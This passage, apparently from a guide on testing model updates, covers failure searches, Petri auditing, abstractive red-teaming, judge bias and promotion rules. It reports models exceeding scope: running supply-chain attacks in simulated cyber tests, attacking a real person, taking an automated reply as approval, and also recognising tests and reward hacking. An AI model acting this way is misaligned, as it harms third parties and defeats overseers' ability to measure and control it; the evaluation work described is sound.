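For failure rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per version. With only 300 trials each, the developer would expect three failures from the incumbent and six from the candidate. That gap could easily arise by chance, even though the candidate really does fail twice as often. A paired comparison could reduce the number of trials to about 780 at best, if the candidate failed every case that the incumbent fails.

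Knowing where the failures are helps much more, and the purpose of the search is to find out. If they all fall within one tenth of the traffic, the failure rates there are 10% and 20%, and the same formula gives about 200 trials per version.

### Giving both versions a fair search

The developer starts by defining the failure precisely enough that two graders would apply the definition in the same way. "Handles cancellations badly" is too vague, but "cancels an order that the customer has not identified" is specific enough. Without a definition, a tester who finds something odd in the candidate can decide afterwards that it counts as a failure.

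The developer then makes the same number of attempts to find failures in each version. Suppose both versions share a fault that 1% of attempts expose. If the developer makes 100 attempts on the incumbent and 300 on the candidate, there is about a one in three chance that the fault will show up only in the candidate and look like a regression.

The search budget includes the number of attempts, the length of each attempt and the resources the system itself can use. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute show that raising the limit on an agent's computing resources changes its measured capability. When people do the searching, spending equal hours on each version may still not amount to equal effort, because a tester who has worked with the current version for a year already knows its weak points.

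The search also has to adapt to each version. It is tempting to collect the incumbent's known failures and run the candidate on them, but those cases are on the list because the incumbent failed them. In this invented example, the developer searches both versions separately, then tests each version on fresh cases of every kind found:

| Kinds of case found by searching | Incumbent fails | Candidate fails |
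|---|---|---|
| The incumbent | 30% | 5% |
| The candidate | 8% | 28% |

A developer who used only the old failures would report a drop from 30% to 5%, but the whole table shows that the two versions are about equally bad in different places. The cases have to be fresh because a search keeps any case that happened to fail, including cases that would pass on a second try.

Similarly, security defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against attacks that adapt to them. This pattern also appears in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026).

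Grading should be blind, so the grader should see the transcripts in random order without knowing which version produced them. This is easy to arrange, although a distinctive writing style can still reveal the version.

Grading mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. Among 10,000 transcripts with a true failure rate of 1%, it flags 90 real failures and 99 harmless transcripts. If the candidate's true rate is 2%, the flagged share rises only from 1.9% to 2.8%, so a doubling of the true rate looks like an increase of about half. It therefore makes sense to check every flagged case again. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had three judge models vote on each apparent success. A developer can also choose judges from different model families.

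Finally, the developer keeps the failures as regression tests that every later candidate must pass. One successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, but blocking that attempt doesn't prove that the cause is gone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for agents that update themselves. The shop should therefore save a dozen variations of the conversation about two open orders and withhold some of them from whoever writes the fix.

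Over time, these tests become a fixed set that developers have learned to pass, so they can't replace a new search for failures. A September 2026 revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Automated auditing with Petri

Testers can write only so many conversations by hand. Petri, the auditing tool from Anthropic's study of automated researchers, can do much of this work. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025. It involves three models: an auditor that runs the test, a target that undergoes it, and a judge that scores the result. An audit of the shop's assistant might go like this:

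1. The developer writes a seed, a short description of the situation to explore, such as a customer with two open orders who wants to cancel one.
2. The auditor plays the customer. It also plays the order system, so when the target calls a tool to look up or cancel an order, the auditor invents a plausible result and no real order changes.
3. The auditor adapts to the target's replies. If the target asks which order the customer means, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a vaguer or more impatient customer.
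4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for the behaviours that the developer has described.

Petri can explore long conversations and dangerous tools without affecting anyone outside the test. Its weakness is that the auditor has to invent a consistent environment. In a programming task, this may include files, error messages and network responses, and a capable target can detect inconsistencies.

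UK AISI encountered this problem when testing GPT‑6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes several remedies. The researchers gave the auditor simple tools for tasks it tended to get wrong, such as calculating a file's digital fingerprint. They also instructed it to notice when the target had detected an inaccuracy, then go back and replace the faulty response.

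Because the auditor adapts, two versions tested with the same seed have different conversations. This makes the search fair, but it adds noise, since the auditor may find a productive approach with one version and miss it with the other. The developer should run each seed several times per version and calculate the confidence interval with runs grouped by seed.

### Searching for kinds of request

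Petri still needs someone to think of the situations. Rahn, Qi and colleagues worked with Anthropic to develop abstractive red-teaming, which searches for the situations too (*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, 2026). It looks for categories of ordinary requests that often make a model break one of its principles.

The method is meant to avoid two problems. Fixed test sets are far smaller than real use, so they miss rare failures. Programs that optimise the wording of a single prompt find failures, but often with text so odd that no user would type it. A category such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles" covers many natural requests, so a failure found there is likely to recur in use.

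Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million public user queries and had a language model describe the features of each. They used the results to train two small models, one that proposes realistic categories and one that writes realistic queries within a category. A reward model r then scores how badly each response y to a query x breaks the principle, and the category's score is the average over k queries:

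R(c) = (1/k) × Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ), with k = 16

The study compared two ways of finding high-scoring categories with random sampling, which draws categories and keeps the best. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category model to propose more of whatever scores well. Query-category iteration keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, prompts a language model to identify what their queries have in common, and tries new queries based on some or all of those features.

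Each method could send the target model up to 102,400 queries. The table shows the average score of the best category each method found for GPT‑4.1‑Mini. Higher scores mean worse behaviour, and they are comparable only within a row because each principle has its own reward model.

| Principle | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
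| No support for illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both search methods also beat random sampling on the other models in this comparison. Iteration needed fewer queries to find bad categories, but reinforcement learning usually found slightly worse ones eventually. With random sampling, a developer could have run over 100,000 queries and still greatly underestimated how bad the same model's failures could be.

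Many of the worst categories consisted of requests that openly invited bad behaviour. Rahn and colleagues therefore added a filter that excludes such requests, and still found surprising failures:

- Llama‑3.1‑8B, asked for a timeline of the distant future, frequently wrote that AI would rule or eliminate humanity.
- Claude Opus 4.1, asked for ideas for unofficial but legal car businesses, often suggested serious crimes.
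- Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, reminisced about its childhood in China.

The last example may be a reasonable way to write a personal essay, so a person still has to read what the search finds. A search that optimises a reward model can also find the reward model's mistakes. The developer has to measure the failure rate separately, by counting failures among new queries in the category, because the scores don't measure it.

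The developer can use a failure rate to estimate the effect on users. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 falls into a category where the model fails 30% of the time. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 300 of these failures daily, but a random test of 10,000 conversations would have only a 26% chance of including at least one failure.

Rahn and colleagues compared search methods, not successive versions of a model. A developer using abstractive red-teaming to decide whether a candidate should replace the current model would run the search on both, then test each on the categories found for the other.

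### UK AISI's comparison of GPT‑6 Astra and its predecessors

UK AISI compared successive models using a targeted search prompted by a real failure. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, it found that agents had acted beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people unconnected to the test. The institute then built a simulated evaluation to measure how often models would do something similar.

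Souly and colleagues had a model write 100 scenarios. In each, the target model has to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge with a defined scope, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be open. They ran each scenario five times through an internal version of Petri, with up to 200 turns per run. Every tool response was simulated, so nothing the models did could affect real systems.

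The testers were looking for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The most severe stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope open-source project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra reached this stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT‑5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT‑5.5 in none, though GPT‑5.5 faced fewer scenarios. These figures exclude runs that involved only milder out-of-scope actions, and some runs reached their limit before they could get further.

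The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only about 90 independent results per model, the 95% interval for the 23-point difference would be about 12 to 34 points.

The choice of scenarios made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing, it reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%). Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to 4 of 49 (8%). The 95% interval for the lower rate is roughly 2% to 20%, so the sentence clearly helped but did not make the behaviour negligible.

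In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. A developer who used requests for permission as a safety metric would therefore have preferred Astra. But the only reply was an automated message telling Astra to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

UK AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, so the 29.2% describes the model without them. The filters would probably have stopped much of what the model did. To decide whether to promote a model, a developer needs results with the filters on to estimate the risk to users, and with them off to know how much depends on the filters working.

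In OpenAI's own tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because Astra may behave better in most office work but worse when it is stuck on a difficult security task with an apparent way out. An average over ordinary tasks would hide the worse behavior.

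In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 100 such scenarios. They also examined the reasoning the models wrote while working, to see why the models stopped short of delivering malicious code.

| Model | Reached the most severe stage | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
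| GPT‑6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT‑5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT‑5.5 both have a failure rate of zero, but GPT‑5.5's result is less reassuring. It mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, and a more capable successor with the same inclinations might get past them. The evidence for why it stopped is indirect, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

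### Contrived tests and models that recognise them

The 29.2% failure rate in these scenarios doesn't predict how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use, because few users will ever give an agent an almost impossible security challenge with an open internet connection. Evaluators should not present adversarial results as such a prediction. The scenarios are contrived, but they matter because something similar had already happened by accident in UK AISI's own tests.

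Models that recognise the test are harder to deal with, because recognition can bias the result in either direction. If a model believes its surroundings are simulated, it may take actions it would otherwise avoid and so look worse than it is. It may also behave unusually well if it suspects someone is testing its safety.

In the follow-up, 89% of Astra's runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% of Sol's and less than 10% of the other models'. Some of the difference between Astra and Sol may therefore come from what they believed about the test. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour concerning because Astra often went ahead while uncertain whether its targets were real, and some of the flaws it claimed to have found in the simulation did not exist. In one case it called a 64-character text fake after miscounting it as 63. They also note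 that the actions violated the instructions whether or not anything was real. That is convincing evidence of disobedience, but weaker evidence that Astra would harm real people.

Among Anthropic's models, recognising the test may have had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and had far lower failure rates. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become safer or better at recognising the test.

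A difference in recognition can create the appearance of progress between two equally safe versions. Suppose both fail in 20% of runs when they don't recognise the test and in 2% when they do. The incumbent recognises it 10% of the time and the candidate 70%:

- Incumbent: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%
- Candidate: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

Reporting the runs in which the model recognised the test separately from the other runs would show that nothing had improved. But this works only if the model mentions its suspicion and the developer notices. UK AISI's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about the simulation when they analysed whole transcripts, so the researchers also had each message assessed on its own.

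Another response is to make tests more realistic. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of the "realism win rate", which measures how easily Petri's transcripts can be distinguished from real use. Anthropic also tested the effect of giving the auditor real deployment resources. Developers can use the win rate to check how realistic a test is before trusting its failure rate.

A developer can also build a test from a real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues condensed the transcript of the July incident to a summary of the work up to a key moment, and let models continue from there with simulated tools. They then added evidence to the summary showing that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that doing so would be out of scope and harm a real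 person. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. A developer therefore can't replace a behavioural test with questions about what the model would do. Even though the test replayed a real case, Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers could not trust the results and excluded it from this part of the study.

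For an ordinary product, real traffic offers many more cases to replay. With customers' permission, the shop could remove personal details from last month's conversations, cut each one off just before an important decision, and let both versions continue. If the old assistant had to ask which order the customer meant, the shop should cut the conversation before that question. Otherwise, the new assistant sees the answer and never has to deal with the ambiguity. After the first new reply, the shop needs a simulated customer again, because the real one was responding to the old version.

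Replayed traffic contains situations in their natural proportions, so rare failures seldom appear in it. The shop can use the search to find a dangerous kind of conversation, then count how often that kind occurs in its records of real traffic. Such a count would supply the 0.4% figure for customers with two open orders, and the shop could use it to estimate the number of wrong cancellations without waiting for them to happen.

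## Testing across model families

A prompt, harness, filter or training method can help one model family and harm another, so a developer who applies a change to several families has to test it on each. Other families are also useful for grading, because a judge or auditor from the candidate's own family may share its errors or favour its style.

### An average can hide the family that got worse

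Suppose the furniture shop licenses its assistant to other shops, which run it on models from three families. A new prompt changes the share of problems solved by +4, +3 and −5 percentage points. The average change is (4 + 3 − 5) / 3, or about +0.7, so a developer who looks only at the average would adopt a prompt that makes the assistant clearly worse for shops using the third family.

The average also weights the three families equally, even if some handle more conversations than others. If the third handles 60% of conversations and the others 20% each, the overall effect is 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.6 points. Guardrails therefore have to apply to each family separately, and the test has to be large enough to measure the effect in each one. With the same number of cases per family, the interval for one family is about 1.7 times as wide as the interval for the average of three.

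Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found a similar pattern. In harness evolution, an AI agent repeatedly rewrites the harness around a model after studying earlier attempts. The researchers ran one such method separately on three models, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are the results when the agent couldn't see the tests that score the tasks:

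| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 71.4% | +1.5 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 75.3% | 69.7% | −5.6 |
| GPT‑5.4 mini | 59.4% | 61.3% | +1.9 |

The average fell by less than a point, but GPT‑5.4's score fell much more. Its drop amounts to about 10 of 178 attempts, so chance may explain much of it. In a separate experiment, the agent could use the tests during evolution, and the researchers scored the result on 34 unseen tasks. The changes were +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points, or roughly one attempt in either direction.

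These experiments used a separate harness for each model. They show that a method for producing changes can work differently on different models, but they don't show what happens when a finished change is moved from one model to another.

### Moving a finished change to another model

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) took ten harnesses that an optimiser had developed with one small model and ran them unchanged on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 108 software-repair tasks. The average gain across the ten harnesses was close to zero on the new models. On DeepSeek, eight of the ten scored below the plain starting harness, though many of these differences were within the noise.

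The table shows three of the harnesses, each named after the method that produced it. The figures are gains over the starting harness, in percentage points.

| Harness | Original model | Qwen3-Coder-480B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessX with VERSE's testing tools | +3.7 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| VERSE with a self-improving optimiser | +4.3 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Self-Harness | +2.5 | 0.0 | −3.4 |

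The harness with the largest gain on its original model slightly hurt performance on Qwen, while the one in the first row improved Qwen even more than its original model. The researchers compared the records of the runs to find out why. With the starting harness, Qwen wrote its code changes through shell commands, where a misplaced quotation mark can ruin an edit. The new harness gave it an editing tool. In all eight tasks that went from failure to success, the earlier attempt had failed because of quotation marks.

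Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that a fix will transfer to other models if it corrects an error many models make, but not if it corrects one model's quirks. They inferred this from one successful harness after seeing the results, but it is still useful for a developer to ask which model's mistake each line of a prompt corrects and whether the other models make it too.

Other studies found better transfer. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a harness with GPT‑5.3‑Codex and tested it on six other models. All six improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. GPT‑4.1, the only one of the six from the same developer as GPT‑5.3‑Codex, improved least. The test had only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT‑5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%.

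The results for prompts are just as mixed. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used search programs to improve eight models' prompts for solving chess puzzles, which are easy to score. In 49 tests of a prompt on a model other than its own, the prompt improved the result 31 times, worsened it 16 times and made no difference twice. The prompt that produced the largest gain on its own model worsened the results of five of the seven others.

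*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) compared four models and found that a model's own prompt raised its score by an average of 3.5 points, while another model's prompt raised it by 1.3. On one of the four kinds of task, predicting a program's input, the model's own prompt raised the score by 3.5 points, but borrowed prompts lowered it by 0.7. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that borrowed prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another.

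A change therefore tends to work best on the model used to develop it, but the studies disagree about whether it helps other models on average. Even if it does, it could harm a particular product. In the chess study, most transfers helped, but a third did harm.

### Larger models and other families

Developers often tune a change on a small model because it takes less compute to run, then use it on a larger model of the same family. Success on the larger model doesn't show that the change works on other families, and a change that works on another family may still fail at another size. For example, Chen and colleagues found that their safety training also worked on larger models, but that finding didn't show whether it would work on other families.

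Size can matter even if the change affects every model in the same way. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, split the effect of a change into gains and losses. Let p be the share of tasks that the model solved before, r the share of its failures that the change fixes, and q the share of its successes that the change breaks. Then

change in success rate = (1 − p) × r − p × q

If a change fixes 20% of failures and breaks 10% of successes, a model that solved half its tasks gains 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. A model that solved 80% loses 4 points, because it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. The change breaks even when the model's original success rate is p = r / (r + q), where r is the share of failures fixed and q is the share of successes broken. In this example, that is 67%. Both effects can be large. When Xia and colleagues tested a harness on a model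 that already solved 73.2% of tasks, the model gained 12.7 points from fixed failures and lost 16.8 from broken successes.

This might also explain why harness evolution seemed to help GPT‑5.4 mini and harm GPT‑5.4, if the difference was real. A small model can also do worse, because it may be unable to follow instructions that a large one handles easily. In *PMPO* (2025), the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters answered 58.0% of questions in a navigation test correctly with its own optimised prompt, but only 50.0% with the prompt of the 14-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, scored 85.2% with the larger Qwen model's prompt, compared with 80.0% with its own.

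A harness is also not guaranteed to work well on a model from the same family as the one it was developed with. *HarnessNet* (2026) describes a harness trained with Qwen3.5-9B for simulated household tasks. A model fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B solved 49.5% of the tasks with this harness, while a Gemma model from another developer solved 68.8%. Both models failed most tasks without it. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), two harnesses were optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 and tested on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One raised Haiku's success rate from 30.0% to 35.6%, and the other raised it only to 30.2%.

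### Judges that favour their own family

A model acting as a judge may give its own answers high marks because it is biased or because they are better. To separate these explanations, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgements of them.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as early evidence that some models favour their own outputs. They then asked whether judges also favour other models from their family. Four judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers from smaller models of the same four families, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

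| Family of the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). A simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

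The judges may have preferred text from their own family partly because it was familiar. They found it easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs, so a developer should always have the judge compare them in both orders.

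These judges were older open models, but *CAREBench* (2026) found a modest effect in newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT‑5.4 were less likely to call an answer on child safety unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference in the grading of short answers taken from a text, perhaps because such answers leave little room for style.

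A judge's bias toward its own model family matters most when the change replaces one family with another. If the shop switches from a Llama model to an equally good Qwen model and a Qwen model grades the answers, the switch will probably look like an improvement. If both versions run on the same model, the bias affects their scores about equally, so most of it cancels out in the comparison. Errors that the judge shares with the candidate don't cancel out this way, because the judge can miss them even when the current version doesn't make them.

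### Different families make the same mistakes

Choosing a judge from another family reduces favouritism but does much less to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure was only 2 points higher for models from the same company, while greater accuracy raised it further. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more errors than a strong model and a weak one.

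Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula for correlated metrics, those ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

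*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure for nine judges from seven families, and almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, on items with 100 human annotations each, so the figure may differ for open-ended answers.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but it was not possible to tell which one from the vote. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

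### Calibrating a panel against people

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from several families, checked against human grades:

1. People grade a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote them.
2. The developer measures each judge's errors on this sample, separately for the two versions.
3. The developer uses part of the sample to choose the judges and the voting rule, and the rest to check the choice.
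4. The panel grades the remaining answers. Its verdict on a case counts as one result, however many judges voted.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting rule because the best rule depends on the pattern of errors, including whether most judges or only a few share an error.

It is important to measure the errors separately for each version. Suppose both versions fail in 20% of conversations, and the judge never flags a good answer. It catches 90% of the incumbent's failures but only 70% of the candidate's, because the candidate comes from its own family. It then reports failure rates of 18% and 14%, an improvement of 4 points that doesn't exist. If s is the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, the developer can correct the reported rate:

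true failure rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

This gives 0.18 / 0.9 and 0.14 / 0.7, both 20%. The correction is only as precise as the estimate of s. If the 70% came from 50 human-graded failures, the candidate's true rate could be from about 17% to 24%, before counting other uncertainty.

Human grades are imperfect too. In the human grades that Awuni and colleagues used, the two graders agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers. Calibration works better for a question with a definite answer, such as whether the assistant cancelled the right order, than for a question of taste.

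If all the judges miss the same fault, the human grades can reveal it, but no way of combining the judges' votes can fix it. The developer then needs a check that doesn't use a judge model. The shop can use a program to compare each cancellation with the order number the customer confirmed, and people can grade whatever a program can't check.

If one of three auditors finds a conversation in which the assistant cancels the wrong order, and someone confirms it, the fault is real even if the other two missed it. An auditor from another model family is therefore useful even if it is weaker overall, as long as it sometimes finds faults the others miss.

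### Restricting a change to one model

A change doesn't need tests on other families if it is meant for one model and runs only on that model. Anthropic has promised to restrict model-specific instructions in Claude Code to the model they are meant for. If the furniture shop uses a single model, it can test its new prompt on that model alone, though using a judge from another family is still worthwhile.

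The restriction has to be built into the software. The shop's program should use the new prompt only for the exact model version that passed the test, and the old prompt for every other model version. This matters if requests go to a backup model when the main one is overloaded, because customers could otherwise get replies produced with a prompt that nobody tested on the backup.

If a change helps some families and harms others, restricting it to the families it helps can also make it worth adopting. If the shop with gains of 4 and 3 points and a loss of 5 keeps the old prompt for the third family, the average gain rises from 0.7 to 2.3 points and no family gets worse. Because the shop chose the two families after seeing their results, it should confirm both gains on new cases. It will also have to maintain two prompts and test later changes with both.

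When the shop moves to a new model, the old approval no longer applies, but the prompt may still be a good starting point. In experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, one harness scored 24.7% when it moved to DeepSeek V3.2, while the plain starting harness scored 28.1%. After one round of adaptation to the new model, the moved harness scored 33.3%.

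## Turning the results into a decision

A decision rule specifies in advance which test results would lead a team to replace the current version. Without one, two teams with identical results can make opposite decisions, because only one of them accepts a small loss on one metric in exchange for a large gain on another. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that a company can't control its risk of shipping a bad change until it has specified exactly which results would lead it to ship.

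### Averaging the scores

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service assistant for food delivery at the Chinese company Meituan. The company wanted to replace GPT‑5.4 with a smaller model of its own, which it retrained five times on that model's confirmed mistakes. Each version worked through the same 559 simulated cases. Simulation accuracy, A, is the share of cases in which the assistant took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and reached the right outcome. The bad-case rate, R, is the share of the same conversations in which an inspection confirmed a mistake. The combined score is their average, with R turned around so that higher is better:

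S = [A + (100 − R)] / 2

A candidate qualifies if its S is at least as high as the current version's. It then has to perform acceptably in a live comparison with GPT‑5.4, and a person has to approve it.

| Version | Simulation accuracy | Bad-case rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth retraining | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 |
| Fifth retraining | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 |
| Fifth, with a different training method | 15.1% | 1.88% | 56.61 |

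The fifth version failed about 6 more cases than the fourth but had about 12 fewer conversations with a confirmed mistake. A rule against getting worse on either measure would have blocked it. Jiang and colleagues instead averaged the two into a single score, so that a larger gain could outweigh a small loss. The average also showed the problem with the model in the last row, which made few mistakes because it handed conversations to a human in the first turn. Any rule that used both measures would have shown this too.

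The formula's weakness is that it gives one bad case the same weight as one conversation with a confirmed mistake. The inspection also covers language and service quality, so that mistake may be anything from a clumsy sentence to a wrong refund. If a candidate raised accuracy to 100%, the rule would allow the bad-case rate to more than double, from 4.11% to 8.94%. The rule also doesn't account for noise, so a candidate exactly as good as the current version passes about half the time, and a slightly worse one passes almost as often.

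A weighted sum is riskier when a system trains on it. Verma's (2026) book about training runs that went wrong, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent that was rewarded for correct answers, with extra points for using evidence and keeping searches efficient. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the extra points were easier to earn. Verma's remedy was to award the extra points only when the answer was right. CARE doesn't train on its combined score, so this problem is less of a risk there.

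### Requiring a gain and limiting each loss

Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessEvolve*, present a method from Huawei in which AI agents repeatedly edit another agent's harness. The tasks come in batches. After each batch, an edit has to meet two conditions:

- gain on the current batch ≥ g
- largest loss on any recent batch ≤ ε

The second condition applies to the worst recent batch, so a gain on one batch cannot offset a loss on another. In the experiments, g was 0, ε was 2.5 percentage points, and the method checked two recent batches of 40 tasks each. An edit therefore didn't have to improve anything, and it could solve one fewer task on each recent batch and still pass.

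The rule passes good edits more often than bad ones, but with batches of only 40 tasks, a single pass is weak evidence that an edit helped. Suppose chance alone flips 5% of tasks in each direction between two runs. An edit with no real effect then passes about 37% of the time, one whose true effect is a gain of 2.5 points passes 57% of the time, and one whose true effect is a loss of 2.5 points passes 15% of the time.

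That may be acceptable in an automated search, where each check has to use few resources and a better check follows. After working through all the batches, HarnessEvolve tests every accepted version on separate tasks and keeps the best. For a single decision about a live product, the rule has two further faults. It measures the gain on the same tasks whose failures prompted the edit, so some of that gain may not carry over to new tasks. And because each accepted edit becomes the new reference, the losses the rule permits can add up over successive edits.

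The experiments don't show how much the rule contributes, because they didn't test the method without the limits on gains and losses. They removed three other parts one at a time. Without one of these, a check for answers copied into the harness, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 80.1%.

### Requiring every gate to pass

Verma recommends a list of gates for models trained by reinforcement learning. The developer sets the thresholds before training, and a program applies them afterwards.

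| Gate | Requirement | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out gain | Larger than the noise between training runs | Do not promote |
| Test size | At least 500 cases | Test again |
| Baseline | Starting model tested with the same script | Block |
| Entropy (variety in word choice) | Above a floor | Run a further test for regressions |
| Reward variance | Attempts at one task still earn different rewards | Block |
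| KL divergence from the starting model | Below a ceiling | Block if a score gain comes with a large shift |
| Format | At most about 5% malformed outputs | Block |

Under this rule, no gain can make up for a broken tool call, and everyone knows the consequence of each failure in advance. The consequences should differ between gates. For example, Verma had seen low entropy in runs that were still improving, so failing the entropy gate blocks a model only if reward variance has also collapsed and the held-out score hasn't changed.

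A rule this strict requires many training runs. In Verma's experiments, the standard deviation between runs was about 5 points, so confirming a 2-point gain would take about 99 runs per version. Few developers can do that many, and the rest will end up promoting only large improvements. Reducing the noise is sometimes easier than adding runs. One of Verma's setups had about a third of the usual standard deviation, so it needed about a ninth as many runs. The thresholds come from one author's work on one or a few processors, so other developers would have to set their own.

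Averaging makes sense for metrics that measure the same harm to the same people, such as two tests of politeness. It makes much less sense when a change helps one customer and harms another, for example when one gets a faster refund but the assistant cancels the other's wardrobe order by mistake. The geometric mean in Anthropic's study of automated researchers is a compromise, because it lets a large gain make up for a small one but not for a loss. Even the CARE paper doesn't average in its final goal. To replace GPT‑5.4, the company's model must come within a set tolerance of GPT‑5.4's quality under every version of the business rules, commit at most as many serious violations, and be cheaper to run.

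### Why "no significant drop" is a weak test

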